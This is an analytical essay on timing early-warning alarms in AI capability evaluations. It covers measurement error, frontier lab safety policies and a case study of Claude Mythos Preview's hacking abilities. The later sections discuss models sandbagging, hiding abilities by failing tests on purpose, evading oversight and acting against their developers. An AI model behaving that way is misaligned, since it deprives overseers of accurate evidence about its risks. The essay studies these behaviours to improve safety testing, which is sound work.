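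Measurement errors can also make the alarm sound too late or too early. If people's recorded times were systematically off, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If measured horizons are too low by that much, a model measured at 28 hours really has a horizon of 65, and the alarm should have sounded at 12. The developer loses 4.3 of its nine months of warning. If measured horizons are too high by the same factor, the alarm could have waited until 65 hours, and the developer takes precautions 4.3 months earlier than necessary. If horizons double every seven months instead, measuring them too low reduces the safe alarm level from 66 hours to 29. The developer then loses 8.4 months of warning, so a model could reach the critical horizon before the next test. These errors matter only if the critical level comes from outside the test, because they would cancel if the developer set both levels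 on the same faulty scale.

Slow tests also leave less time to act. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. In the example, a six-month test would have the same effect as six more months of response time, lowering the alarm from 28 hours to 9.

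### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

The formula assumes that when a model scores below the alarm level, its true ability is below that level too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no behavioural test can establish this. Tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do.

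Their main example comes from computer security. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, could exploit only 5% of the examples of one common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The scaffold raised the odds of success on one attempt almost 50-fold. If success responds to ability as GPT-5's did, a year of progress at the present rate raises the odds about 6.5-fold, so the scaffold was equivalent to about two years of progress. That is far more than the nine months of warning in the earlier example.

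Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers can forecast dangerous capabilities from precursors. The method assumes that a measurable precursor exists and that testers will detect it before the dangerous capability appears. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so that a model gains both between one test and the next. The two may also appear together if a third factor, such as a better training method, produces both. More frequent testing would help if the gap is small, but not if there is no gap.

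Developers can reply that they don't need certainty, because they can test with the best scaffolds and additional training, then leave a margin for whatever they have missed. If a model fails a well-run test, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal it 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 8%. If the test would reveal the ability only 30% of the time, the chance drops only to 23%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the quality of the elicitation, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody knows how to measure. Testers can at least estimate it from how often later scaffolds have revealed abilities that earlier tests missed.

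Testers can also use experience to set the size of the margin. On software repairs, for example, better scaffolds helped Claude Opus 4.5 much less than they had helped Claude Sonnet 3.5. Barnett and Thiergart thought newer models might depend less on scaffolds, though they called this prediction very uncertain. A margin large enough for GPT-4 Turbo may now be larger than necessary.

The reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, since developers can retrain a model for the test and attackers usually can't. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. If the danger is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, testers have to draw out whatever the model itself can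 do, including abilities it has hidden by failing on purpose. Further training can expose some hidden abilities, but only those for which people can supply examples. Such a model could also do harm inside the company before its release, so a test just before release may come too late.

### Alarms in safety policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies, most of which define dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them. Some also set a warning point that comes before a model reaches those levels.

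Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, comes closest to the formula. It defines Critical Capability Levels for hacking, weapons, manipulation and AI research, and sets an "alert threshold" below each. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. But the framework gives no numbers, so outsiders can't work out how much warning Google expects. Google may also raise a threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense when a precursor turns out to be easier than expected, but it also lets a company dismiss an inconvenient alert.

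Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer and tests every three months, but the company later dropped the buffer. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives an example in which effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in methods, grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer of effective compute would last about ten months. If three of those months passed before the next test, seven would be left to respond. If progress were twice as fast, as METR recently found at Anthropic, the buffer would last five months and leave two to respond.

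Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024. It had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and that the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or pose significantly greater risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

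Anthropic's current threshold for automated research would give warning late. A model can cross it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. By the time anyone could observe this, the acceleration would already be under way. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework is still the basis of its approach. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. High is therefore a precursor to Critical, although it is also dangerous in itself. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after a few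 days of testing a model called Astra, the company concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra had the capability. Treating an uncertain result as a warning is a sensible answer to Barnett and Thiergart. But OpenAI needed the stricter controls at once and had to pause work that lacked them, so the High rating hadn't led it to prepare fully for the next level.

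Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as the threshold for intolerable risk. Models below the yellow line need only routine monitoring. Those between the lines need stronger protections and controlled release, and crossing the red line means suspending development or release. The lab sets the lines by asking who might cause harm, in what setting, and what abilities they would need. In July 2025, none of the 18 models it tested had crossed the yellow line for hacking, though several were smaller than their developers' best models.

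Yellow lines and OpenAI's High level are defined by what a model can do, so they give less warning when progress speeds up. A yellow line two doublings below the red line would give 14 months of warning if each doubling took seven months, but only about seven months at the present rate. To keep the same amount of warning, the developer would have to lower the line.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

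In April 2026, nine months after the Shanghai tests, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the model so good at hacking that it initially gave access only to selected organizations, to let them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of hacking ability and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

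This lead is mostly in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, serious flaws recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model found only one new minor flaw.

Earlier tests had given some warning, but how much depended on what they measured. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The first row comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

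| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 16 steps | 22 steps |
| Simulated attacks completed | none | 3 of 10 |

Counting finished attacks would have shown almost none in February and many in April, but counting completed steps would have shown that the model was already halfway to a finished attack in February. This pattern is typical of tasks in which every stage must succeed. Suppose an attack has five independent stages. A model that completes each stage 35% of the time will finish the attack 0.5% of the time, while one that completes each stage 85% of the time will finish it 44% of the time. A precursor test should therefore score the stages separately. Anthropic later did something similar on another set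 of browser flaws and found that only models since Opus 4.6 had made any progress on the harder stages, and that Mythos Preview was the first to complete them reliably.

Before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote of "early signs of AI-enabled exploit development" in its previous model's work. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump. But if Opus 4.6 was the warning, it came only about two months before the capability arrived.

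The trend also gave too little warning. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. This seemed fairly secure, because the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded the trend.

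If the response and the gap between tests take nine months in total, the alarm should be set at 46% of the critical horizon for an eight-month doubling time, and at 27% for a 4.7-month doubling time. Neither figure allows for a model that jumps ahead of the trend. If a jump could be worth J months, the developer has to add J to L + G in the formula. With the 4.7-month doubling time, a seven-month jump lowers the alarm to about 9% of the critical horizon, and a 13-month jump, the top of Epoch AI's range, lowers it to 4%. An alarm set that low would sound long before most models became dangerous, and developers would be tempted to ignore it.

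Tests were also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the AI Security Institute's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a deliberately small token budget. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5, which hid much of the difference between the two models. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was in fact close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger, so testing each new model only once would have missed a large part of the improvement.

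Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that its ability to do so came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. This resembles the third factor that worried Barnett and Thiergart, because one cause can raise a precursor and a dangerous capability together. Mowshowitz's reading in *Claude Mythos #3* is more hopeful. He thinks the model fits the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, though the renewed ability to increase size is effectively a break. If he is right, the size of a planned training run is itself a precursor. The developer knows that size months before there is a model to test, but outsiders usually don't.

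Whether the warning came early enough depends on the response. Anthropic could restrict access to its own model almost immediately. Repairing the world's software takes much longer, and when Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Anthropic also seems to have acted without a formal threshold, since even the current July version of its policy has none for hacking.

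### Could self-assessment be a precursor?

An agent's ability to judge its own limits might also give warning of more dangerous abilities. An agent that wanted to avoid detection would benefit from knowing which actions it was likely to get wrong. A model that was sandbagging, or deliberately appearing weaker than it is, would need some idea of its real ability in order to produce a believable score. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks for which it is still developing tests. Google has begun to track "stealth and situational awareness", which covers a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to discover and use details of its setting. Google's definition doesn't mention whether the model can judge its own abilities.

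Self-assessment would be a useful precursor if it improved before the dangerous ability did, and by a fairly consistent interval. A few cases wouldn't be enough to show this, because even if the order were random, self-assessment would come first in five out of five independent cases about 3% of the time. Researchers would also have to compare models of similar general ability, since general progress could improve both skills without either predicting the other. And they would have to measure how well models distinguish tasks they can do from tasks they can't, using tasks of matched difficulty, because overconfidence falls automatically when tasks become easy. No published study appears to have done this.

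Even if self-assessment tests reliably forecast what future models could do, they might leave developers little time to respond. Brief training greatly improved small models' self-assessment, so a developer could turn a poor score into a good one much faster than it could prepare for the consequences. Testers could allow for this by training a copy of the model to assess itself and testing the copy. But a model that was good at judging its abilities might also be good at hiding them, which would make its answers least reliable when a warning was most needed.

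Ranking an agent's failures by its own estimates, as suggested earlier, would be more direct, and the Firefox flaws would suit this. Anthropic could ask Opus 4.6 to estimate its chance of exploiting each flaw, then check whether Mythos Preview succeeded mainly on the flaws that Opus 4.6 had rated highest. The estimates would have to predict Mythos Preview's successes better than a record of how far Opus 4.6 got on each flaw. If they did, asking Opus 4.6 for estimates would have given a warning that two successes in several hundred attempts did not.
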